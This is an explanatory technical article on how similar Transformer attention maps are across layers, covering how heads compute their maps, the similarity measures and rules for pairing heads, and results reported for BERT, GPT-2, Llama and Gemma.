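# Similarity of attention maps across Transformer layers and what it shows about redundant computation

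## What is an attention map, and what would it mean for a layer to repeat one?

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually a text, through a stack of layers with the same structure. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the design for machine translation. Nearly all large language models and many image classifiers now use some version of it. Inside each layer, units called attention heads compute weights that determine how much each element of the sequence draws on every other element. The table of weights that one head produces for one input is its attention map.

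A model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer computes 144 attention maps for a single input, and many of them are similar, especially in neighbouring layers. In *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) concluded from this similarity that much of the computation is redundant. Whether that follows depends on what a head does with its map and on what "redundant" means.

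### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments such as "ing", or punctuation marks. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original Transformer) that encodes both the token and its position.

From there on, every token has its own running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer reads from the streams, computes something and adds the result back in. At any depth, a stream is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added, so layer 8 receives what layer 7 received plus layer 7's own contribution. Some recent models change this arrangement. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) widens the stream into several parallel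 vectors per token and mixes them between layers.

A standard layer consists of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network that handles each token separately. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out that only the heads carry information from one token to another, and say that language models usually have 12 to 96 layers or more.

### One head, step by step

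A head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, which are learned during training and then stay the same for every input. The example below shows how a head computes its output for "barks" in the three-token input "The dog barks". The numbers are invented, and the example omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that comes before the head.

The head multiplies the stream of "barks" by W_Q to get a query, here (1, 2, 0, 1). It multiplies every token's stream by W_K to get the keys (0, 0, 1, 0) for "The", (1, 1, 0, 1) for "dog" and (0, 1, 1, 0) for "barks". The dot product of the query with each key measures how well the two match. It is 0 for "The", 4 for "dog" and 2 for "barks".

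Next the head divides these by the square root of the number of entries in the query, √4 = 2, which gives the attention logits 0, 2 and 1. The division keeps the logits from getting too large. Vaswani and colleagues noted that the variance of the dot product of two random vectors grows with the number of entries, and they suspected that very large logits would leave the next step with gradients too small to train on.

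The next step is softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The three exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, their sum is 11.11, and the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. These weights are non-negative, sum to one, and form the row of the attention map for "barks". Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 5, 7 and 6 would have produced the same row.

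The head now uses the row. It multiplies each token's stream by W_V to get a value vector, say (1, 0) for "The", (0, 2) for "dog" and (1, 1) for "barks", and takes the weighted sum:

0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 2) + 0.24 × (1, 1) ≈ (0.33, 1.58)

Finally W_O, the output projection, stretches this short vector back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds it to the stream of "barks". For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the computation is:

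A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k)

output = A V W_O

Here A is the attention map and d_k is the length of a query or key. The original Transformer ran eight such heads in parallel in each layer, with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each. Textbooks usually describe the layer as joining the heads' results end to end and projecting them together. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals projecting each head's result separately and adding them all to the stream, so it makes sense to examine heads one at a time.

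### Causal and two-way attention

A language model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token. Such models therefore apply a causal mask, which sets every attention logit for a later token to minus infinity, so that softmax gives that token a weight of zero. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) defines the mask as a table with a 1 wherever the token being attended to comes no later than the token attending to it, and a 0 elsewhere. In two-way attention, every entry is 1.

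To complete the example, let "The" have the query (0, 0, 0, 2) and "dog" the query (0, 0, 2, 0). The same head then gives these two maps:

| Row for | With causal mask: The, dog, barks | Two-way: The, dog, barks |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1, 0, 0 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 |
| dog | 0.73, 0.27, 0 | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 |
| barks | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 |

BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in blanked-out words, uses two-way attention. Vision Transformers do too. Their tokens are square patches of an image, which have no order in time. An image of 384 by 384 pixels, cut into patches 16 pixels wide, makes 576 tokens.

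Whether a model uses a causal mask affects any comparison of its attention maps. Under a causal mask, the first row is 1 followed by zeros in every head of every model, trained or untrained, and the next few rows can differ in only a few entries. Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured BERT and a Vision Transformer, which do not use causal masks, so their figures cannot be assumed to hold for causal models.

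### Where a head reads and what it copies

The four matrices fall into two pairs. W_Q and W_K only produce the map. W_V and W_O determine what the head takes from the tokens the map gives weight to, and what it then outputs. Elhage and colleagues treat the pairs as two separate circuits, here called the query-key part and the value-output part.

They justify the separation with a thought experiment in which they run the model once to record every attention map, then run it again with those maps held fixed, so that the query-key parts no longer have any effect. In the simplified models they study, which have no feed-forward networks, the final scores for the next token are then a linear function of the input tokens, because everything non-linear was in the choice of where to read. Researchers can use the same method to test whether one map can replace another, by substituting a map from a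 different layer for the recorded one.

The map therefore describes only half of what a head does. Suppose a second head has the same row for "barks", 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, but its value vectors are the negatives of those above. It produces (−0.33, −1.58), and if its output projection is also the same, it exactly cancels what the first head wrote. A comparison of their maps would still score the two heads as identical. Something like this may happen in real models. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some heads remove information that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream.

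A deep layer's attention map depends on the outputs of earlier heads as well as on the text, because its queries and keys are computed from residual streams those heads have already changed. A head in layer 2, for example, can attend to tokens based on what a head in layer 1 wrote to their streams. Two layers can therefore compute the same row of attention weights from different information.

### Why repetition would matter

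An attention map has a cell for every pair of tokens, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of cells and the computation needed to fill them. Phuong and Hutter's example sentence, "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", has a map of 49 cells if each of its 7 words is a token, and 1,296 cells if each of its 36 characters is.

For n tokens and a stream of width d, Bhojanapalli and colleagues count 4d²n + 2dn² operations in a layer's attention. The first term covers the projections. Half of the second term comes from comparing queries with keys, and half from mixing values. The two terms are equal when n = 2d, so in a model of width 512 the second term is larger beyond 1,024 tokens.

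A layer that reused all its maps from another layer would skip the query and key projections and the comparisons, which make up half of each term in attention's computation. It would still compute its values and mix them. Reuse can therefore save at most half of attention's computation, and a smaller share of the whole layer's, because the feed-forward network still has to run. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) studies a similar saving between two different models that share a tokenizer.

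A full attention map is often impractical at the lengths that current models accept. DeepSeek-V4 takes up to a million tokens, for which a single map would have a trillion cells, about half of them masked. Its layers instead merge neighbouring tokens into compressed entries and attend mainly to those. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 model releases in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* and found that a growing number mix several kinds of attention across their layers. One kind, linear attention, compresses earlier tokens into a running summary and produces no rows of softmax weights to compare, so findings about full attention maps cover only some of the layers in such models. The survey also lists the reuse of selected results across layers as an emerging design, so the question of repetition is still relevant in models that don't compute full maps.

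The other reason concerns what the model is doing. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Sharing Attention Weights for Fast Transformer*, argued that maps should resemble each other because they reflect dependencies in the language, such as the link between a subject and its verb, which is the same at every layer. Suppose that heads in layers 7 and 8 both give "barks" a row with most of its weight on "dog". Layer 8 may fetch the same information a second time, repeating a step of the model's reasoning. Or another head may have since added information about which dog it is to the residual stream at "dog", and layer 8 may fetch that instead. Both cases produce the same pair of maps, so anyone counting the distinct steps in a model's computation needs other evidence to tell them apart.

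### Three senses of redundancy

The literature uses one word for at least three properties.

A layer repeats another layer's attention map when the two maps are alike. Xiao and colleagues compared the maps across layers of a six-layer decoder, the half of a translation model that produces the output, using a standard distance between probability distributions. The self-attention maps of layers 2 to 6 were almost the same.

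**Replaceability** means that one map can stand in for another without loss. The same researchers let neighbouring decoder layers share a single set of weights and tested the result on ten translation tasks. The average BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 27.37 to 27.31. But they retrained the models with the sharing in place, so the other weights could adapt, which makes this an easier test than swapping maps inside a finished model.

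An attention map is **dispensable** if the model does as well without it. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a 24-layer BERT without attention in 12 of its layers. Its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another was 87.3%, compared with 87.97% for the full model and 87.75% for a version in which 12 layers reused maps from other layers. Half the attention layers were nearly dispensable on this task, though the loss in accuracy was larger than the spread of about 0.3 points between runs of the full model.

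Evidence for one of these properties is not evidence for the others. For example, two maps can be nearly the same without one being able to replace the other. If 0.05 of the weight in the "barks" row moves from "dog" to "The", the old and new rows still overlap by 95%. With the value vectors used above, the output barely changes. But if the value vector of "The" were (100, 0), the first number of the output would rise by 5, and a later layer could well react to that. How much a small difference between maps matters depends on the value vectors, which the maps do not contain.

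A map can sometimes be replaced by a very different one, either because the head writes so little to the residual stream that any map would do, or because retraining may adjust the head's value-output part to suit the new map. Two identical maps, though interchangeable, can both be necessary if one head uses its map to copy a noun's number and the other uses its map to copy the noun's meaning. A model may also perform well with a head removed but badly if the head is kept and given a map that makes it add the wrong tokens' values to the stream.

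Writers on the subject do not always distinguish similarity from redundancy. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a study of models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes, notes that similar representations alone do not establish functional redundancy. It also cites work on the Llama and Qwen language models in which the layers that looked redundant depended on the objective used to identify them.

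*Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) also defines redundancy, counting attention as redundant if a linear formula can predict its output for a token from that token's own stream just before the layer. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, scores 0.84 on this measure, where values near 1 mean that attention retrieves almost nothing new. Because the measure compares a layer only with its own input, a head can score close to 1 even if its map resembles no other map in the model.

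## How is the similarity of two attention maps measured?

The similarity score for two layers' attention maps can depend heavily on the formula for comparing two maps, the choice of heads to compare, and the method of averaging the results. In an example below, the same two layers score 0.4 under one rule for pairing heads and 1 under another.

### Comparing two rows

Take the input "The dog barks loudly", and suppose that a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 give "loudly" these rows:

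p = (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1)

q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1)

The layer 8 head gives 0.2 less weight to "The" and 0.2 more to "dog".

Bhojanapalli and colleagues use total variation similarity. For two maps A and B with n rows each, it is

S(A, B) = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ ½ Σⱼ |Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ|

In the example, the absolute differences are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0. Half their sum is 0.2, so the similarity is 0.80. Adding up the smaller of the two weights at each token gives the same number (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1), so the score is the share of weight that the two heads place on the same tokens. The score depends only on how much weight differs, not on how that weight is spread over the tokens.

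Jensen-Shannon divergence builds on an older quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ), which becomes infinite if q is zero at a token where p is not. Comparing each row with the average of the two, m = ½(p + q), avoids this:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Here m is (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), the two KL terms are 0.028 and 0.026, and the divergence is 0.027. Identical rows have a divergence of 0, and rows with no token in common have a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69. With base-2 logarithms the maximum is 1 and the example gives 0.039, so a reported value is hard to interpret without knowing the base. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) used this divergence as the distance between every pair of heads in BERT, then plotted the heads in two dimensions.

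A small Jensen-Shannon divergence can be misleading, because for similar rows it grows roughly with the square of the difference. The two-token rows (0.65, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.65) give the most weight to different tokens, yet their divergence is only 0.046 with natural logarithms. *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes distributions as highly similar when the divergence is below 0.05.

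Cosine similarity treats the rows as arrows and measures the angle between them:

cos(p, q) = Σⱼ pⱼqⱼ / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

where ‖p‖ is the square root of the sum of p's squared entries. The example gives 0.34 / (0.648 × 0.583) = 0.90. Multiplying weights together makes the largest ones dominate, so two heads that both favour one token strongly will score high almost regardless of what they do with the rest.

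Pearson correlation is the same formula applied after subtracting each row's mean, which is 1/n for a row of n weights. The rows become (0.35, −0.05, −0.15, −0.15) and (0.15, 0.15, −0.15, −0.15), and their correlation is 0.73. Moving every weight in a row the same fraction of the way toward 1/n doesn't change the correlation. For example, (0.425, 0.225, 0.175, 0.175) is halfway between p and a uniform row, and its correlation with p is exactly 1. If either row is uniform, the correlation is undefined. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses one minus the correlation as a distance between heads' attention profiles. It counts a profile as matching a template when their correlation is at least 0.50, a threshold at which one accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other.

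The formulas can also disagree about which of two pairs is more alike. Suppose two other heads both give 0.8 of their weight to "The", but one gives the remaining 0.2 to "dog" and the other gives it to "barks":

| Measure | (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation similarity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (0 = identical) | 0.027 | 0.139 |
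| Cosine similarity | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.73 | 0.91 |

The heads that share a peak on "The" are the closer pair by cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, but their Jensen-Shannon divergence is five times that of the other pair, because each head gives weight to a token that the other gives none. This disagreement between the measures matters in language models because many heads have an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives much of the attention regardless of the text.

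None of the four formulas accounts for the distance between tokens. A head that attends only to the previous token and a head that attends only to the one before that have a total variation similarity of 0, the same as two heads that attend to tokens far apart. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) compared eight measures for scoring predictions of where people look in a picture, and found that only the earth mover's distance accounts for spatial distance. It multiplies the weight that must be moved by how far it must move.

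The same study tested how the measures respond to missing weight. Setting a quarter of the most-viewed pixels to zero cut the overlap score, which has the same formula as total variation similarity, from 1 to 0.78. Pearson correlation fell to 0.85. Kullback-Leibler divergence rose to 2.55, which is worse than the 2.09 for a map with no content. This makes Kullback-Leibler divergence a poor choice for attention maps with many weights near zero.

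### Comparing all the heads of two layers at once

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare the internal representations of networks. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, applied it to attention. For each layer they build a table with one row for every pair of words and one column for every head, and fill each cell with the weight that the head gives to that pair. They subtract each column's mean. If X and Y are the resulting tables for two layers,

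CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. XᵀY has a cell for each pairing of a head in one layer with a head in the other, and the cell is large when the two heads' weights rise and fall together. The score runs from 0 to 1. It needs no head matching, and the layers can even have different numbers of heads, since, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes, only the number of samples has to agree.

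CKA can reach its maximum of 1 even when no head in one layer matches any head in the other. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists rotation among the changes that do not affect CKA, and a rotation here means mixing the heads of a layer in certain proportions. Suppose two heads in layer 7 have the attention rows (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1), and two heads in layer 8 have (0.46, 0.25, 0.25, 0.04) and (0.25, 0.46, 0.04, 0.25). Computed on these rows alone, CKA is exactly 1, but no head in layer 7 has a total variation similarity above 0.79 with any head in layer 8.

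Linear CKA can also be well below 1 when every head has an identical head in the other layer. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that linear CKA is sensitive to duplicated features. If layer 7 has two heads whose weights are uncorrelated and equally variable, and layer 8 has eight copies of one and one of the other, CKA is 9/√130, or about 0.79.

CKA and a head-by-head comparison measure different kinds of similarity. Wu and colleagues found more similarity between different models when they compared the best-matching heads using Jensen-Shannon divergence than when they used CKA. They inferred that the models have some heads that behave alike, even though their full sets of heads differ.

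*A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) also shows that different versions of CKA give different values on the same data. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which CKA stayed high even though changes to a model's representations had lowered the model's accuracy by more than 15 percent. In another experiment, researchers altered representations to produce CKA scores chosen in advance while hardly changing what the models did. Both experiments concern representations, not attention maps, but they are a reason not to treat CKA as a measure of shared function.

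### Which head to compare with which

The other measures compare one head with another, so they need a rule for choosing the pairs. Head 3 of layer 7 has no natural partner in layer 8, because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads and the order of a sum makes no difference. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) includes renumbering the heads, along with their matrices, among the changes to the weights that leave attention's output the same.

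Let each layer have two heads, and consider the row for "loudly" again. Call three possible rows

u = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)

v = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7)

w = (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4)

The total variation similarity of u and v is 0.4, and w scores 0.7 with either of them. The rules then give these scores for three arrangements of heads:

| Layer 7 | Layer 8 | By position | At random, on average | Best match for each layer 7 head | Best match for each layer 8 head | Heads averaged first |
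|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, v | v, u | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u, u | u, v | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| u, v | w, w | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

When layer 8 has the same two maps in the opposite order, matching by position gives a similarity of 0.4 and best match gives 1. Mu and colleagues tried both rules on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. Matching by position found about as much similarity as random pairing, and best match found much more.

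Best match can pair several heads with the same head in the other layer. If layer 7 has u twice and layer 8 has u and v, both heads in layer 7 are matched to the u in layer 8, and the score is 1 even though layer 8 also has a v. Starting from layer 8 gives 0.7, because v has no good match in layer 7. A test of whether layer 8 could reuse maps from layer 7 should therefore start from layer 8, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues do when they compare each layer with the one before it.

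Alternatively, each head can be allowed only one partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. If the heads have maps u and u in layer 7 and u and v in layer 8, the two pairs score 1 and 0.4, an average of 0.7 from either direction. *Learning Consistent Temporal Grounding between Related Tasks in Sports Coaching* (2026) uses the algorithm to pair the heads that matter for two tasks, after first pairing those with the same number. Pairing by number makes sense there because both sets come from the same layer, so equal numbers mean the same head, but it would be arbitrary across layers.

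Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that best match makes the Hungarian algorithm unnecessary. They ask whether a head reappears when the same model is retrained from a different random start, and for that purpose two heads can harmlessly share a partner. Shared partners would matter for counting how many distinct maps a model computes.

Averaging the heads of each layer before comparing layers removes the need to match heads, but discards the differences between them. It can give a perfect score to two layers that have no map in common. If the layers have equal numbers of heads and are compared by total variation or Jensen-Shannon divergence, they always look at least as similar after averaging as they do under a one-to-one pairing of heads. Mu and colleagues use averaging for their main comparison of layers and report matched heads separately.

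Another option is to average the similarity over every pair of heads. *EIT* (2022) does this with the cosine similarity of different heads within one layer, which is a reasonable way to measure how varied those heads are. Between layers, this average would give lower scores to layers with more varied heads. For example, a layer with heads u and v, whose similarity is 0.4, would score only 0.7 against an exact copy of itself.

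### What averages and maxima do to the score

To chart the similarity of all pairs of layers, Bhojanapalli and colleagues find the most similar head in one layer for each head in the other, then keep only the highest of these scores. In a model with 12 heads per layer, each value in the chart is the highest of 144 scores. If one pair of heads scored 0.9 and the other 143 scored 0.2, the chart would show 0.9. Wu and colleagues average the best-match scores over all heads, which would give 0.26. Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude from the chart only that at least one head is redundant in layers that score high, and they plot the remaining heads separately for adjacent layers.

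The maximum similarity also rises with the number of candidate heads. When Bali and colleagues let a head match any head in the other model, instead of only those in the same layer, the scores rose slightly, and they attributed the increase to the larger number of candidates.

A head's similarity score depends on whether we average over inputs before or after choosing its best-matching partner. Suppose a head has two candidate partners, one scoring 1 on prose and 0.4 on computer code, the other the reverse. With equal amounts of prose and code, both candidates average 0.7, so choosing a partner after averaging gives 0.7, while choosing the best partner for each input and then averaging gives 1. Bhojanapalli and colleagues average over 10,000 inputs first and then fix the partner, which is the stricter method and the relevant one for a model that always reuses the same head. An average of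 0.7 can still describe either a head that overlaps its partner by 70% on every input or one that matches it perfectly on some inputs and poorly on others.

For a single input, *EIT* computes the cosine between each pair of corresponding rows and averages the results, so every row counts equally. Bali and colleagues flatten each map into one vector and compute a single cosine, so rows with sharp peaks count for more. For example, if two maps both have the row (1, 0, 0, 0), and their only other rows are (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) in one and (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) in the other, averaging by row gives 0.74 and flattening gives 0.87.

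Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so the first row is the same in every map. If every token attends to itself in one head and to the first token in another, the two maps agree only in that row. Their similarity score is still 0.20 on a text of 5 tokens, but it falls to 0.02 on a text of 50. Bali and colleagues found that similarity between separately trained models dropped sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute the drop to more varied interactions between tokens, but the first row's shrinking share of the map would also lower the scores.

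Mu and colleagues avoid most of this by comparing only the row for the last input token, which can attend to everything before it. Their mathematics problems average 450 tokens, so they use about one row in 450. This row shows how the model attends to the context just before it starts to answer, and its similarity between layers could be higher or lower than the average over all rows. They also checked a token generated at step 1,024 and again found strong similarity between layers.

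Merging tokens also affects the measured similarity. Wu and colleagues combine word fragments into whole words by adding up the attention that a word's fragments receive and averaging the attention that they give. This lets them compare models with different tokenizers, but it also makes two heads look identical when they attend to different fragments of the same word.

Masked entries are zero in both maps, and whether they affect the score depends on the measure. They add nothing to total variation, Jensen-Shannon divergence or cosine. They do change Pearson correlation, because the zeros lower the mean and then count as agreement. Suppose the second token's row in a causal map of four tokens is (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) for one head and (0.3, 0.7, 0, 0) for the other. The correlation is −1 over the two permitted tokens but 0.52 with the masked zeros included, enough to pass a threshold of 0.50.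 CKA also subtracts a mean, so it can rise in the same way. Wu and colleagues define both Pearson correlation and CKA over all words or word pairs in a sentence, and they study GPT-2, which is causal. The mask may therefore account for part of the similarity they find between GPT-2's layers with these two measures.

### Comparing attention logits

Some comparisons use the attention logits instead of the map. Adding the same number to every logit in a row leaves the map unchanged but changes the cosine similarity. For example, the logit rows (20, 22, 21) and (22, 20, 21) have a cosine similarity of 0.997 because both consist mainly of a shared offset of 21. After softmax they become (0.09, 0.67, 0.24) and (0.67, 0.09, 0.24), which overlap by only 42%. Subtracting each row's mean from its logits gives (−1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), whose cosine similarity is −1.

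Mu and colleagues report that the cosine similarity of the logits in adjacent layers stays close to 1, while that of queries, keys and values is near 0. They take this as a sign that layers attend in similar ways despite working with different features. The cosine they describe is not centred, so a shared offset in the logits could produce the same result even if the maps differed. Their Jensen-Shannon figures come from the weights after softmax, so such an offset cannot have inflated them.

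## How similar are the maps of different layers in trained models?

In a 24-layer BERT, most heads have a counterpart in the previous layer that puts at least 60% of its attention weight on the same tokens. Even the best-matched heads overlap by only about 80%. Measurements on newer and larger language models are compatible with these figures when converted to the same scale. The studies agree less on which layers resemble each other, partly because they paired and averaged heads in different ways.

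### Translation models, GPT-2 and XLNet

Xiao and colleagues made an early comparison on an English-German translation model with six decoder layers of eight heads each. They computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between same-numbered heads in different layers and averaged the eight results. The self-attention maps of layers 2 to 6 were nearly identical, but those of layer 1 differed. The decoder also attends to the source sentence, and the maps for this attention varied more across layers. They were similar mainly within groups of two or three adjacent layers.

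Heads with the same number matched surprisingly well, given that the numbering is arbitrary. Perhaps the heads within each layer were so alike that almost any pairing would have given a low divergence. Short sentences may also have lowered the divergence. The training data contained none longer than 80 words, and under the decoder's causal mask the first few rows of any two maps cannot differ much.

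Wu and colleagues compared attention maps from two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, which learns to predict words in shuffled order. They ran the models on the development set of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences. To compare two layers, they matched each head in one layer with the head in the other whose map was most similar. Maps from the same model or family were more alike than maps from different families. In GPT-2, all layers except the bottom ones had very similar maps.

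Layers at the same depth in different models did not always have similar attention maps. GPT-2's maps at every depth resembled those in the bottom layers of the larger BERT, while the maps in XLNet's lower layers resembled those in the upper layers of the smaller BERT and the middle layers of the larger one.

In the same study, the residual stream vectors were clearly most alike in neighbouring layers, but the attention maps showed this pattern only in some cases. Similarity within a model was so high overall that it often hid any extra similarity between neighbours. The charts may also have obscured the pattern, because each one covers all six models and uses much of its colour range for the contrast between them, which makes smaller differences within a model hard to see.

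Wu and colleagues also trained BERT and XLNet further on four language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and compared the maps before and after. The maps in the bottom layers changed little, and those in the top layers changed most. Many higher layers had a head very similar to one in the first layer. Some of BERT's top layers resembled every other layer. XLNet's top layers, however, were quite unlike the rest after training on whether one sentence follows from another. How much the top layers resemble the others therefore depends on training as well as architecture.

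### Individual heads in BERT and a Vision Transformer

An average over heads can hide a few heads that have no close match in other layers, so Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared heads separately. They measured total variation similarity in two BERT models, using 10,000 Wikipedia examples, and in a 12-layer Vision Transformer, using 10,000 images. In all three models, the best-matching heads were most similar between adjacent layers. Layers were more similar to each other in the Vision Transformer than in the BERT models.

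For each layer of the 24-layer BERT, they then ranked the 16 heads by how well each one matched its closest counterpart in the layer before:

| Head, ranked by similarity to its best match | Total variation similarity |
|---|---|
| Highest of 16 | about 0.8 |
| Fifth-lowest | about 0.6 |
| Lowest | below 0.5 |

They concluded that the majority of heads compute similar attention to the previous layer, while some compute something new. The claim about the majority depends on whether a score of 0.6 counts as similar. Twelve of the 16 heads score at least 0.6, but a head at 0.6 is far from a copy, since it puts 40% of its weight on different tokens from its best match. The lowest-ranked head shares less than half of its weight with any single head in the previous layer.

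### Llama and Gemma

Mu and colleagues measured the similarity of attention maps across layers in four larger language models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Google's Gemma 7B. They used 100 inputs from each of four tasks. Short sentences for translation and questions about everyday physics averaged about 40 tokens, passages with repeated mentions of the same event about 120, and school mathematics problems about 450. They compared only the row of each map for the last input token.

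When the heads of each layer were averaged first, the divergence between most pairs of layers was around 0.1 or lower, and between neighbouring layers it was below 0.05. Comparing heads individually, for neighbouring layers of Llama 3 8B on the mathematics problems, gave higher figures. Pairing heads by position gave a mean divergence of about 0.2, roughly the same as pairing them at random. Pairing each head with its best match brought the mean below 0.1 in most layers.

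These results are hard to set beside those for BERT because they use a different measure. But the two measures constrain each other. If δ is the share of weight that differs between two rows, so that their total variation similarity is 1 − δ, then with natural logarithms

ln 2 − h((1 + δ)/2) ≤ JS ≤ δ ln 2

where h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x). Rows such as (0.65, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.65) sit at the lower limit. The upper limit applies when all the weight that differs is on tokens the other head ignores. Both limits hold for averages too, because the lower one curves upward as δ grows and the upper one is a straight line. They give these ranges for the four models, or for Llama 3 8B where heads are matched:

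| Comparison | Divergence | Total variation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Heads averaged, neighbouring layers | below 0.05 | at least 0.69 |
| Heads averaged, most pairs of layers | about 0.1 | 0.56 to 0.86 |
| Best match, neighbouring layers | below 0.1 in most layers | at least 0.56 |
| By position or at random, neighbouring layers | about 0.2 | 0.39 to 0.71 |

If the divergences are in base 2, the similarities would be somewhat higher.

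The BERT scores fit within the range for best-matched heads. If they rise steadily from the lowest-ranked head to the highest, they average about 0.65. The two studies therefore don't conflict, but the range for Llama is too wide to show whether its attention maps repeat across layers more than BERT's do. Llama 3 8B also has 32 heads per layer, twice as many as the 24-layer BERT, so each head has more candidates for a best match.

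Much of the attention in these models goes to the first token, which acts as an attention sink. To check whether this alone produced the similarity, Mu and colleagues removed the first token, rescaled the remaining weights and repeated the head-averaged comparison for Llama 3 8B on the physics questions. The divergence between neighbouring layers was still around 0.05. By the same conversion, their head-averaged attention rows overlap by at least about 69% on the remaining tokens.

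### Layers that stand apart

The early layers are the most consistent exception to the general similarity. In the translation decoder, layer 1 differed from the others, and in GPT-2, the bottom layers did. In Gemma 7B, the first four of 28 layers differed from the other 24, which were all much alike. In Llama 3 8B, layers 1 and 2 differed from the rest, as did layers 11 to 14, although those four resembled each other.

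Mu and colleagues also list the five tokens with the most weight in each layer of Llama 3 8B, again averaging over heads. For one mathematics problem, the second layer puts 55% of its weight on a comma and no more than about 2% on the first token, while the third layer puts 78% on the first token. These neighbouring layers can therefore share at most about a quarter of their weight. The first and second layers share at most about a third, because the first layer spreads its weight widely and puts very little on the two tokens that receive most of the second layer's weight.

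Deeper in the model, the first token has a large effect on the score. On the same problem, layers 25 and 26 give it 73% and 79% of their weight. The listed tokens account for an overlap of 81%, of which the first token contributes 73 percentage points. Layers 9 to 16 give the first token only 17% to 36% of their weight, while every layer from layer 19 on gives it at least half. This probably explains part of why layers 11 to 14 look different from the later ones. It can't be the whole explanation, since layers 9 and 10 also give the first token little weight and are not outliers.

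The last layer can be an outlier as well. Here it differs in the final token, a colon that ends the prompt, which gets 9% of the weight in layer 31 and 22% in layer 32. On the physics question in the same list, the final token's share also rises at the last layer, from 11% to 21%.

Mu and colleagues found nearly the same arrangement on all four tasks. In Llama 3 8B, layer 1 was consistently unlike the other layers, while layers 5 and 6 were alike. They conclude that similarity between layers is inherent to the model and does not depend on the task. Their evidence supports this for fairly short prompts, but the boundaries are not exact. For the two prompts in their token list, they describe the divergent stretch as layers 11 to 17 instead of 11 to 14. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that further training could change the arrangement, at least in the top layers.

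*VSPrefill* (2026), a study of faster processing for long prompts, reports that the set of tokens receiving substantial attention depends strictly on the input. The similarity between two layers' maps can still be stable across tasks, because both maps can shift to the same tokens with each new prompt.

### Long inputs

The longest of Mu and colleagues' tasks averaged only 450 tokens. In *Compressing KV Cache for Long-Context LLM Inference with Inter-Layer Attention Similarity*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a version of Llama 3 8B that they had further trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. They compared heads with the same number in different layers, using the attention-map rows for the last tokens of each input. They report that consecutive layers attend in highly similar ways to distant tokens, meaning those that are neither at the very start of the text nor among the most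 recent.

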